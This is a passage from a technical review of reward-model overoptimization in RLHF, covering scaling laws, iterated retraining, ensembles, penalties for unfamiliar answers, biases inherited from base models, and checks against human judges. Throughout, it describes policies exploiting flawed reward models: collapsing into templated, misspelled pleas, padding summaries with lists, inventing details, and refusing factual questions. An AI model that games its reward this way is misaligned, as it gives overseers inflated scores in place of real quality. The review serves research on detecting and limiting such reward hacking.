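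With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. Under loose constraints, most of the largest models did best after only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse as they continued to drift from the reference model. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

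Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL, which is essentially the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The results support a win rate that rises and then falls as KL increases, but each win rate came from 256 prompts and has a standard error of about three percentage points, which makes it hard to tell which of the two laws describes the curve better.

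The cause is a form of underspecification. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives an implicit reward, β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] up to a constant, which DPO fits to the comparisons. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, that the reference policy gives A and B equally often, and that the data contain two comparisons of A with B, one won by each, and none involving C. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. Any policy that gives A and B equally often therefore minimizes it, whether it gives each half the time or almost always gives C.

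In standard RLHF, the reward model would also give C an arbitrary score, but the KL penalty would act on C directly during tuning. In DPO, the penalty acts only through the answers in the data. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

They also checked whether the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons predicts the quality of the summaries, and found no discernible relationship among models of the same size. The weaker models relied most on length, but length was not the whole explanation, since correcting for it changed the trade-off between KL and win rate without removing the hump.

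### Retraining the reward model between rounds

An obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons from the tuned policy, retrain the reward model and tune again. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each gains (d/k)[a − b log(d/k)], and the total is

d (a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining therefore adds b d log k to the gain. With the invented constants above and d = 10.3, the gain rises from 1.55 to 2.62 with two rounds and to 3.69 with four, so the third and fourth rounds together add as much as the second alone. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to d.

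Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and most of the proxies 70 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They varied three choices:

- The training data for the new reward model could be the latest comparisons only, all comparisons so far, or a sample of constant size from all rounds.
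- The reward for tuning could come from the latest reward model, from an ensemble of all the models so far, or from a single model with their averaged weights.
- Each round could start from the original reference policy, from the last tuned policy, or from a mixture of the two.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed at a KL beyond about 200 nats and became negative, meaning that tuning had made the policy worse. By the fourth round, every way of combining the comparisons kept the score positive even at high KL, provided that tuning restarted from the reference policy. Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage must come from the amount of data, since the fourth reward model then trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. But training on only the latest comparisons, which didn't increase the amount of data, also helped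 considerably, so fresh answers are useful in themselves. Combining reward models added little further improvement with the small proxies, but more with proxies of 160 million parameters.

The policy used to start each round strongly affected the results. Policies that continued from the last tuned version kept their earlier mistakes and had lost much of the variety in their answers, which limited what further tuning could achieve. Their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Mixing the weights of old and new policies gave steady progress but could not recover runs that had gone badly wrong. Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable choice, though it discards the previous round's tuning. It also differs from Gao's calculation, in which the policy keeps moving away from the reference policy and the reward models do not improve.

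Gains levelled off after about three rounds for most methods. As the proxy's average score approached the gold model's, each new round had less error to correct. Some overoptimization remained under every combination of choices. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which can differ even when their averages agree. In every round, the mismatch between the distributions grew again at high KL.

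A developer would probably see a smaller benefit than these numbers show. The first reward model learned from only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao's proxies barely beat chance with fewer than 2,000, so there was unusual room for improvement.

### How gains grow with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, they argue that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

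√min(log M, K).

Up to a point, more optimization helps. Beyond it, only more comparisons can.

The proof uses a simplified world with a very large number of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs of answers without knowing the rewards and learns which answer in each pair is better. The policy must then pick a suitable answer for a new prompt.

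Two separate limits apply. One is the earlier KL bound, σ√(2K). The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they reveal nothing about any others, which can only be expected to be average. Even with perfect knowledge of every answer in the data, the policy could do no better than pick the best of the suitable ones, of which there are about 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Together,

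gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

A policy can come close to this. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy then draws about exp(K) suitable answers from this group at random and keeps the highest-ranked. For large M and K, its gain approaches σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). If labels are noisy, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win achieves the same growth, given enough data.

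Aouad and colleagues describe the two bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other, since log √M is half of log M. The gap can be wider for realistic amounts of data. If 1% of answers suit a prompt and there are 100,000 comparisons, the upper bound is 3.9 standard deviations and the formula for the achievable gain gives 1.7.

### Testing the law

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts came from a public website where people compare chatbots, and a 4-billion-parameter chatbot wrote the answers. The gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers for each of up to 1,000 prompts, so the total number of pairs, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The researchers then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with every proxy and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They also tried exponential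 reweighting of the sampled answers.

They fitted four formulas, each with two free constants, to the peak gold scores from ten values of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, under best-of-n:

| Proxy | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
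| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M. For the smallest proxy, the difference is not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fits significantly better.

The two formulas are hard to tell apart over this range. When scaled to agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise. The difference grows with more data. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the rise seen so far under √log M and 74% under log M. Returns diminish quickly under both formulas, with each tenfold increase in data bringing an improvement no larger than the last.

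Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained proxies from three model families on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons and applied best-of-64 sampling. As the number of comparisons grew, the share of the proxy's gain not matched by the gold score fell from 42% to 25% and then to 17%.

### Setting the KL budget

The theory suggests letting the KL budget grow with log(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Nobody knows p for a real system, so the rule can't be used to calculate the budget, but it can be used to adjust one that already works. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by about 2.3 nats, and with twice as many, by about 0.7. For best-of-n, whose KL is close to log n − 1, this means raising n in proportion to the number of comparisons.

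The evidence for this advice is weaker than the good fits suggest, because the fits are to the height of the peak and the advice is about the KL at which it occurs. The theory also assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data. With such a proxy, an excessive KL budget neither helps nor hurts, so the formula levels off where performance with real proxies declines. The formula therefore can't be used to estimate how much harm an excessive budget would do.

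Developers who use reinforcement learning have particular reason to be careful with the rule, because Aouad and colleagues tested it on selection from a fixed set of answers and did not train a policy. With 1,000 comparisons, the data limit in their bound is at most 7.6 nats, but Wolf's policies collapsed only beyond about 200 nats with roughly that much data. This fits Gao's observation that reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n. A KL budget worked out for best-of-n would probably stop reinforcement learning far too soon.

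### What a synthetic judge cannot show

A gold model is itself a reward model trained on preferences, so even a proxy that matched it perfectly would inherit its mistakes. Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out this additional source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. For instance, labellers may choose answers that only appear to do what they asked.

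The gold model is also far more consistent than a group of people. It gives each answer a single score, so its preferences never form a cycle, and its judgement of a pair doesn't vary with hidden context. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that such consistency could lead to qualitatively different conclusions about overoptimization. When GPT-4 compared answers using a single prompt, it agreed with human labellers 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (66%), but it did not reproduce their variability. The final simulator combined 13 differently prompted judges and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and it reproduced the overoptimization seen with human feedback.

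The gold model and the proxies may also share errors. If both overrate confident prose, a policy that becomes more confident will raise both scores, and the increase will look like real improvement. Gao and colleagues, whose gold model and proxies were all GPT-3 models, give this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human judges.

Reward models built on the same base model can share biases even if their training data differ. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Llama favoured words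 about individual achievement and freedom. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings.

Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the gold model and the proxies, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it, since developers train many models on similar text. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models from the same product line, and the base models of these two belong to the same families as two of the three kinds of proxy. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91% of test pairs, but judges from an unrelated family agreed with them on only 85% to 86%.

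Errors that only the gold model makes can distort the results in the other direction. Optimization moves the policy toward answers unlike those that either the proxy or the gold model was trained on, so part of a measured decline could come from the gold model's errors rather than from worse answers. In the riddle example, the gold model wrongly scored the sentence about potholes higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

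Finally, an average gold score can hide large changes in behaviour. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the gold score had levelled off, but policies tuned against different proxies had learned very different habits. The researchers asked the policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies tuned against a Qwen proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% to 95% before tuning. Those tuned against a Llama proxy invented details 17% to 30% of the time, but they also left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The prompts used to calculate the average gold score rarely included either kind of question.

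## Experiments that train many reward models on the same preferences

With only one reward model, a researcher cannot tell how much of a score comes from people's comparisons and how much from chance in training. Training many reward models on the same comparisons separates the two, because the models should agree on scores that the comparisons determine and can differ on the rest.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

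Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch on web text five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed, to produce 25 reward models for each task and size.

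Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies by a chat assistant. In the third task, the reward model judged whether a news summary was consistent with the article, and it learned from labels on single examples. The table gives accuracy on held-out data in percent, with the standard deviation across the 25 models:

| Size | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual consistency |
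|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| Large | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| XL | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

A developer who looked only at these figures would have little reason to prefer one seed to another.

### Disagreement after selection and tuning

The models came apart once the researchers optimized against them. In one test, a reward model picked the best of n answers and the other models then scored its pick. These are the average scores for Reddit summaries with the XL models:

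| n | Model that made the choice | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the score from the reward model that made the selection had risen by 2.21 points. Reward models that shared its pretraining showed 89% of that gain, and those with different pretraining showed 76%. Among those with different pretraining, the share was no higher for large models (74%) than for base models (80%).

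The share is 76% at n = 4, 16 and 64. Two jointly Gaussian scores with equal spread and a correlation of 0.76 would produce the same constant share. The disagreement up to n = 64, a drift of about 3.2 nats, therefore looks like the regressional effect, in which part of every gain is luck, with no sign of a sudden breakdown.

The models also often picked different answers from the same 16 candidates. Two XL models with different pretraining seeds chose the same summary only 40% of the time and the same assistant reply 44% of the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed on 57% of summaries and 55% of replies. Random choices would agree 6% of the time. The two best summaries out of 16 may be almost equally good, so the gap in scores is a better guide than the agreement rate to how much the disagreement matters. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues describe best-of-n as promoting outputs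 on which reward models are more likely to disagree in an earlier version of the study, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the policy every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during tuning, most of all with a weak KL penalty, and was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs with the same one. Range restriction may explain some of the fall, because a tuned policy's five summaries can be very alike and so hard to rank. But it cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of pair, since both ranked summaries from the same policies.

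In these results, underspecification matters more as tuning moves the policy away from answers like those in the training data. The base model's seed has a larger effect there, and the policy adapts to the peculiarities of the one reward model it is tuned on. Two developers with the same comparisons and training code could end up with noticeably different policies because their base models had different seeds.

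### What disagreement can and cannot reveal about error

It would be convenient if disagreement between reward models measured their error, because it requires no human labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why it measures only part of it. Suppose each of J models makes an error c that they all share plus an error u of its own, and that all these errors are independent. Then

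variance of the error in the mean score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. The shared error does not appear in the second formula.

If five reward models have no shared error (Var(c) = 0) and their individual errors have variance Var(u) = 1, their disagreement is 0.8, but the error variance of their mean is only 0.2 because most of the individual errors cancel. If instead Var(c) = 0.9 and Var(u) = 0.1, their disagreement falls to 0.08, while the error variance of their mean rises to 0.92.

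No analysis of the scores alone can recover the part of the error that all the models share. If five models all give an answer 3 points, the true reward may be 3, or it may be 1 with all five models 2 points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Finding shared errors therefore requires either outside evidence, such as human judgements or an exact check of the answer, or further assumptions about the errors. Strong disagreement is still informative, because if five models on the same scale give an answer five different scores, at least four of them are wrong.

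About 24% of the gain did not appear when scored by reward models with different pretraining. This figure probably underestimates the error, because all 25 models learned from the same labels and the same kind of text. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier experiment that compared two reward models trained on separate halves of a preference dataset. Both came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the comparison may have understated reward hacking.

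### Reward models built on different base models

Changing the seed is about the smallest possible change to pretraining. In practice, developers choose between base models from different companies, which differ in their training text, design and instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues, whose one-word questions exposed different values in reward models built on Gemma and Llama, examined the consequences of this choice in January 2026.

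Exhaustive token search scores every token in the vocabulary as a one-token answer. This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring answers without sampling from a policy, so the result depends only on the reward model.

The researchers measured the difference with a list of words that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency (individual goals) and communion (relationships). They gave the ten reward models 27 wordings of a prompt asking for the best thing ever and another 27 asking for the worst. The Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did when the prompt asked for the best thing, and the pattern reversed when it asked for the worst.

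The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Llama models also had more communion words than agency words, so their preference for agency is only relative to Gemma.

Comparing these ten models does not isolate the effect of the base model, because their size and training data also differed. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama models had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues ran a better test by training pairs of reward models, built on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 training steps, and stayed roughly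 constant for the remaining 5,600. The base models' word probabilities showed the same split before any preference training, which suggests that it comes from pretraining.

More data helped. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. The gap did not close in two other cases:

- Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma ones. Their difference from the other two families persisted after 100,000 comparisons.
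- A pair of reward models from another developer, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

The second case is weaker evidence than it appears from the number alone, because that developer's training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its leanings too. In their own runs, Christian and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which could have a similar effect. Neither result establishes how many comparisons full retraining would need.

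The largest limitation is that the answers are single words. Preference datasets consist mainly of much longer answers, so single words are far from the training data, where we would expect underspecification to be severe. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, but those are still short. The study also did not tune a policy on these reward models, so how much the difference would affect ordinary conversation is unknown. The difference is not necessarily an error, since neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer to the question. If people's comparisons provide little information about which word to prefer, the base model determines the reward model's preference.

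### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. They compared four ways of combining the scores: the mean, the median, the lowest score, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes answers whose scores vary more across the ensemble.

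Taking the median or lowest score across an ensemble makes sense only if its reward models share a zero point, but training on comparisons leaves that point arbitrary for each prompt. The researchers therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The earlier question with three possible answers shows how the rules behave. Answer B is right and 100 words long, and answer C is wrong and 250 words long. In one three-member ensemble, two members have learned the accuracy reward and the third has learned the length reward. In another, all three members give one point for accuracy and one for every 50 extra words. All of these reward functions fit the comparisons of A and B equally well.

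| Rule | Score of B in both cases | Score of C if one member rewards only length | Score of C if all members split the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 | −1.1 | 4 |

In the first case, the mean still picks the wrong answer because one member overrates it so much. The other three rules pick the right one. In the second case, every rule picks the wrong answer. The members agree perfectly, so a cautious rule has no disagreement to penalize.

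In the experiments, ensembles clearly improved on single reward models. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data, evaluated the results. With best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, it scored the chosen summary higher than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time for a single XL model, 87.3% for the mean of five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for the mean of five pretraining seeds. The rule for combining the scores mattered less. With five pretraining seeds, the win rates ranged from 88.3% for the lowest score to 90.0% for the mean. More cautious rules did slightly better only at the smaller model sizes.

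Reinforcement learning put more strain on the ensembles. The table gives the judge's average score for summaries from policies tuned with two strengths of the KL penalty, β, with the mean as the rule for both ensembles:

| Size of reward models | β | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Base | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
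| Large | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Large | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| XL | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| XL | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With base models, loosening the penalty made the summaries worse whether or not the researchers used an ensemble. With large models, it improved the summaries only when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds. With XL models, it improved them for the single reward model and both kinds of ensemble, and the two ensembles did equally well. For summaries, varying the pretraining seed helped most where the individual reward models were weak. But pretraining a model five times costs far more than fine-tuning it five times.

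The judge probably overrated all of these policies, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. The researchers also had PaLM 2, a large Google language model that had not trained on those comparisons, choose between the tuned and untuned answers. Ensembles still did better than single models, but PaLM 2's choices showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the policy drifted.

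### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that policies tuned on assistant replies began to answer in lists. The share of list answers rose to about half for the policy tuned against the ensemble and for those tuned against three of its five members. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies, so the labels gave no reason to reward them.

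Policies tuned to summarize Reddit posts doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the posts. The preference labels did slightly favor both traits, but tuning greatly amplified them. Policies tuned for factual consistency wrote increasingly short summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors. Ensembles gave only small improvements on this task.

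The researchers did not ask people to rate these answers, and some users may like lists. But the policies had moved far outside the range of the human comparisons, and the ensembles, which used five different pretraining seeds, did not prevent this. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

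*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about ensembles whose members come from repeated runs of one training procedure. As the ensemble grows, tuning on its mean score gives a true reward that approaches the result of tuning on the procedure's average reward function. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. A large ensemble is therefore nearly as good as the true reward if the average reward function is right, but it will consistently overrate lists if that function does.

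Recent experiments suggest that reward models share much of their error. When Afrin and Shihab averaged four reward models, the error of the average was about what 1.5 independent models would produce. However, they measured error against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look exactly like errors shared by all four models, so the true number of equivalent independent models could be higher.

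In a second test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 attempts at school mathematics problems with checkable answers. The five together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average. None of five other rules for combining their scores did significantly better than the plain mean. The language model that wrote the attempts was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed modest differences between rules.

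*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried a similar approach during training, using several language models to judge a policy's solutions to mathematics problems. Combining the judges made the reward smoother, but late in training the combined reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, as also happened with a single judge.

### Why an earlier study was more hopeful

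Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had concluded a few months earlier that ensembles could practically eliminate overoptimization. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and, in the main experiments, proxies of 44 million. They also ran versions with 25% of the labels flipped at random, to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

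With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score, or its mean minus a multiple of the variance, prevented any decline in the gold score, but taking the mean alone did not when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but stopped it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

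The studies reached different conclusions partly because they defined errors differently. Coste and colleagues used the gold model both to provide the labels and to judge the results, so they did not count errors that it shared with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, checked the results with a judge that had not been trained on those labels, and examined the answers directly.

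The kind of noise probably matters too. Randomly flipped labels contain no pattern for every member to learn, so much of the damage they do probably differs between members, and an ensemble can remove that part. This would explain why the gains were larger with noisy labels. But human comparisons contain regularities, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which all the members learn.

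The studies also measured drift differently. Coste and colleagues followed the gold score over a single run of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty strength, for 20,000 steps in most cases, until it had roughly converged. They argue that a policy in the middle of a run may not yet have reached as high a reward as its KL divergence allows, so a shorter run can end before the worst exploitation appears. The step counts are not directly comparable because the training set-ups differed.

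Both studies found that an ensemble of five reward models works better than a single one, and that ensembles work best when combined with a KL penalty.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If reward models agree on an answer only because they all extrapolate in the same way, a developer needs another way to tell that the answer is unlike the data they were trained on. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) propose a method for best-of-n that needs only one reward model. They call it caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that gives a learning agent a bonus for reaching situations it cannot yet predict.

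The method trains a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal state partway through its layers. The predictor trains on ordinary answers from the policy, without human labels. It becomes accurate on answers of that kind and stays inaccurate on others, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Best-of-n then selects the answer with the highest value of

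score − λ × (squared prediction error),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra cost per answer is about that of running the reward model once more, whereas an ensemble needs several reward models.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters on problems that have a checkable answer. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any n, followed by the percentage at n = 512:

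| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the decline and exceeded the reward model's best accuracy. Yu and colleagues describe the combination's accuracy as rising steadily with n, although their figures include a small drop from 82.6% to 81.1%.

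In the other two rows, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. On BigBench-Hard, the combination still lost 7.5 points between its peak and n = 512. To choose λ, a developer would therefore have to know already how far to trust the reward model, which is uncertain.

Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. The prompt required the model to end with its answer in a fixed format. In one example, a long, wrong solution that did not use this format ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Familiar answers tend to follow the format, so a preference for them can raise the measured accuracy without selecting better reasoning.

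Yu and colleagues found that accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor reproduced the reward model's internal state, but at most 74.9% when it reproduced the output of a random network. Larger predictors matched the internal state more closely but generally selected worse answers, because they were also accurate on unfamiliar answers.

Yu and colleagues prove that caution outperforms ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting where the reward model scores familiar features of an answer exactly right and makes errors only on unfamiliar ones. Real reward models also mis-score familiar answers, and the penalty does not correct those errors. The penalty also lowers the score of an excellent answer if it is unusual.

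So far, the evidence for caution comes from best-of-n, where the policy's weights never change. Under reinforcement learning, the policy could learn to produce answers that the predictor scores as familiar but that still exploit the reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also found that more caution in the first stage of training, which meant holding the policy closer to its reference model, made the policy exploit the reward more in the second. The policies trained first on a fixed dataset and then on their own answers, scored by an ensemble of three reward models.

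## Experiments that check the reward model against people

Human judgement can expose errors that all reward models share. The most direct test is to tune several policies to different degrees, ask people to compare the policies' answers, and check whether the reward model predicts their choices.

### Summaries at increasing drift

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tuned policies to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model and a range of KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The researchers had shifted the reward model's scores so that the users' summaries averaged 0. A summary with a score of 1 should therefore beat a typical user's summary about 73% of the time.

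Light tuning improved the summaries. With more tuning, people's preference for them fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

Of the policies whose samples the researchers published, the most heavily tuned had drifted 250 nats from the reference policy. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 150 times as likely under this policy as under the reference policy. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Misspelled remarks about negative effects on his progress followed, and the summary ended with a plea to change "this dumbass shitty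 ass policy pls".

Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a lost job followed almost the same template, including the misspellings. The policy had collapsed to a single kind of answer, one of the two things the KL penalty is meant to prevent. The researchers note that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

Another of their tests suggests where the pleas for help came from. They took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about 66% of the time, while their 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it only about 25% of the time. Roughly two thirds of the posts in the dataset are about relationships, and such posts often ask for advice. The heavily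 tuned policy had trained against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter model, which may well have had the same weakness.

### How far the result carries over

That earlier reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, but only about 2,600 of them included a summary from a policy tuned by reinforcement learning, and that policy had drifted just 1.8 nats. The final reward models were trained on about 18,000 additional comparisons, of which about 12,000 involved policies tuned against the earlier model, with drifts of up to 19 nats. This much better coverage of tuned summaries may keep the final models reliable at higher drifts.

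Stiennon and colleagues' main policies had drifted much less than 250 nats. The smaller one had drifted 18 nats, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had not been tuned against the reward model. The larger one had drifted 14 nats and was preferred about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length. A drift of 14 to 18 nats was therefore compatible with a large real improvement on this task.

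The researchers also checked how often various judges agreed with a labeller about two summaries from the same policy:

| Judge | Summaries from the untuned policy | Summaries from the tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Larger reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Smaller reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |

The larger reward model's agreement with labellers fell by about 7 points, but agreement between labellers fell by about 10 (standard error 6). This is probably because the tuned policy's summaries were harder to tell apart (range restriction), not because the reward model got worse.

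However, this check cannot reveal an error that affects all of a policy's answers equally. If tuning adds the same plea to every summary and the reward model overrates it, both summaries in a pair gain the same undeserved points, and the reward model can still rank them correctly. The error appears only when people compare the tuned policy's summaries with summaries from another source, as they did in the experiment with different KL penalties.

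Human ratings also support a finding from the work with gold models. At the same average reward, labellers judged summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had drifted further from the reference model. KL divergence alone is therefore a poor guide to when a policy will fail. Labellers also rated summaries chosen by best-of-n with n up to 2,048. Quality peaked sooner and much lower when summaries were chosen by ROUGE, the older measure of word overlap, than when they were chosen by a reward model.

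### Two reward models from two halves of the data

Having people compare every policy is slow and expensive, so Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic also tried a cheaper check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked with a chat assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in some conversations and the more harmful one in others, where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

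The researchers split about 140,000 of these comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They tuned a policy against a reward model from the first half and scored its replies with one from the second. For their largest models, with 52 billion parameters, the two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for tuning gave the higher score, and the gap grew. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

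Like a test set in machine learning, this check can expose errors caused by the particular comparisons in one half of the data. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot expose errors that both reward models share. Diverging scores are therefore evidence that overoptimization has begun, but it may have begun before the scores diverged.

### Accuracy among the best answers

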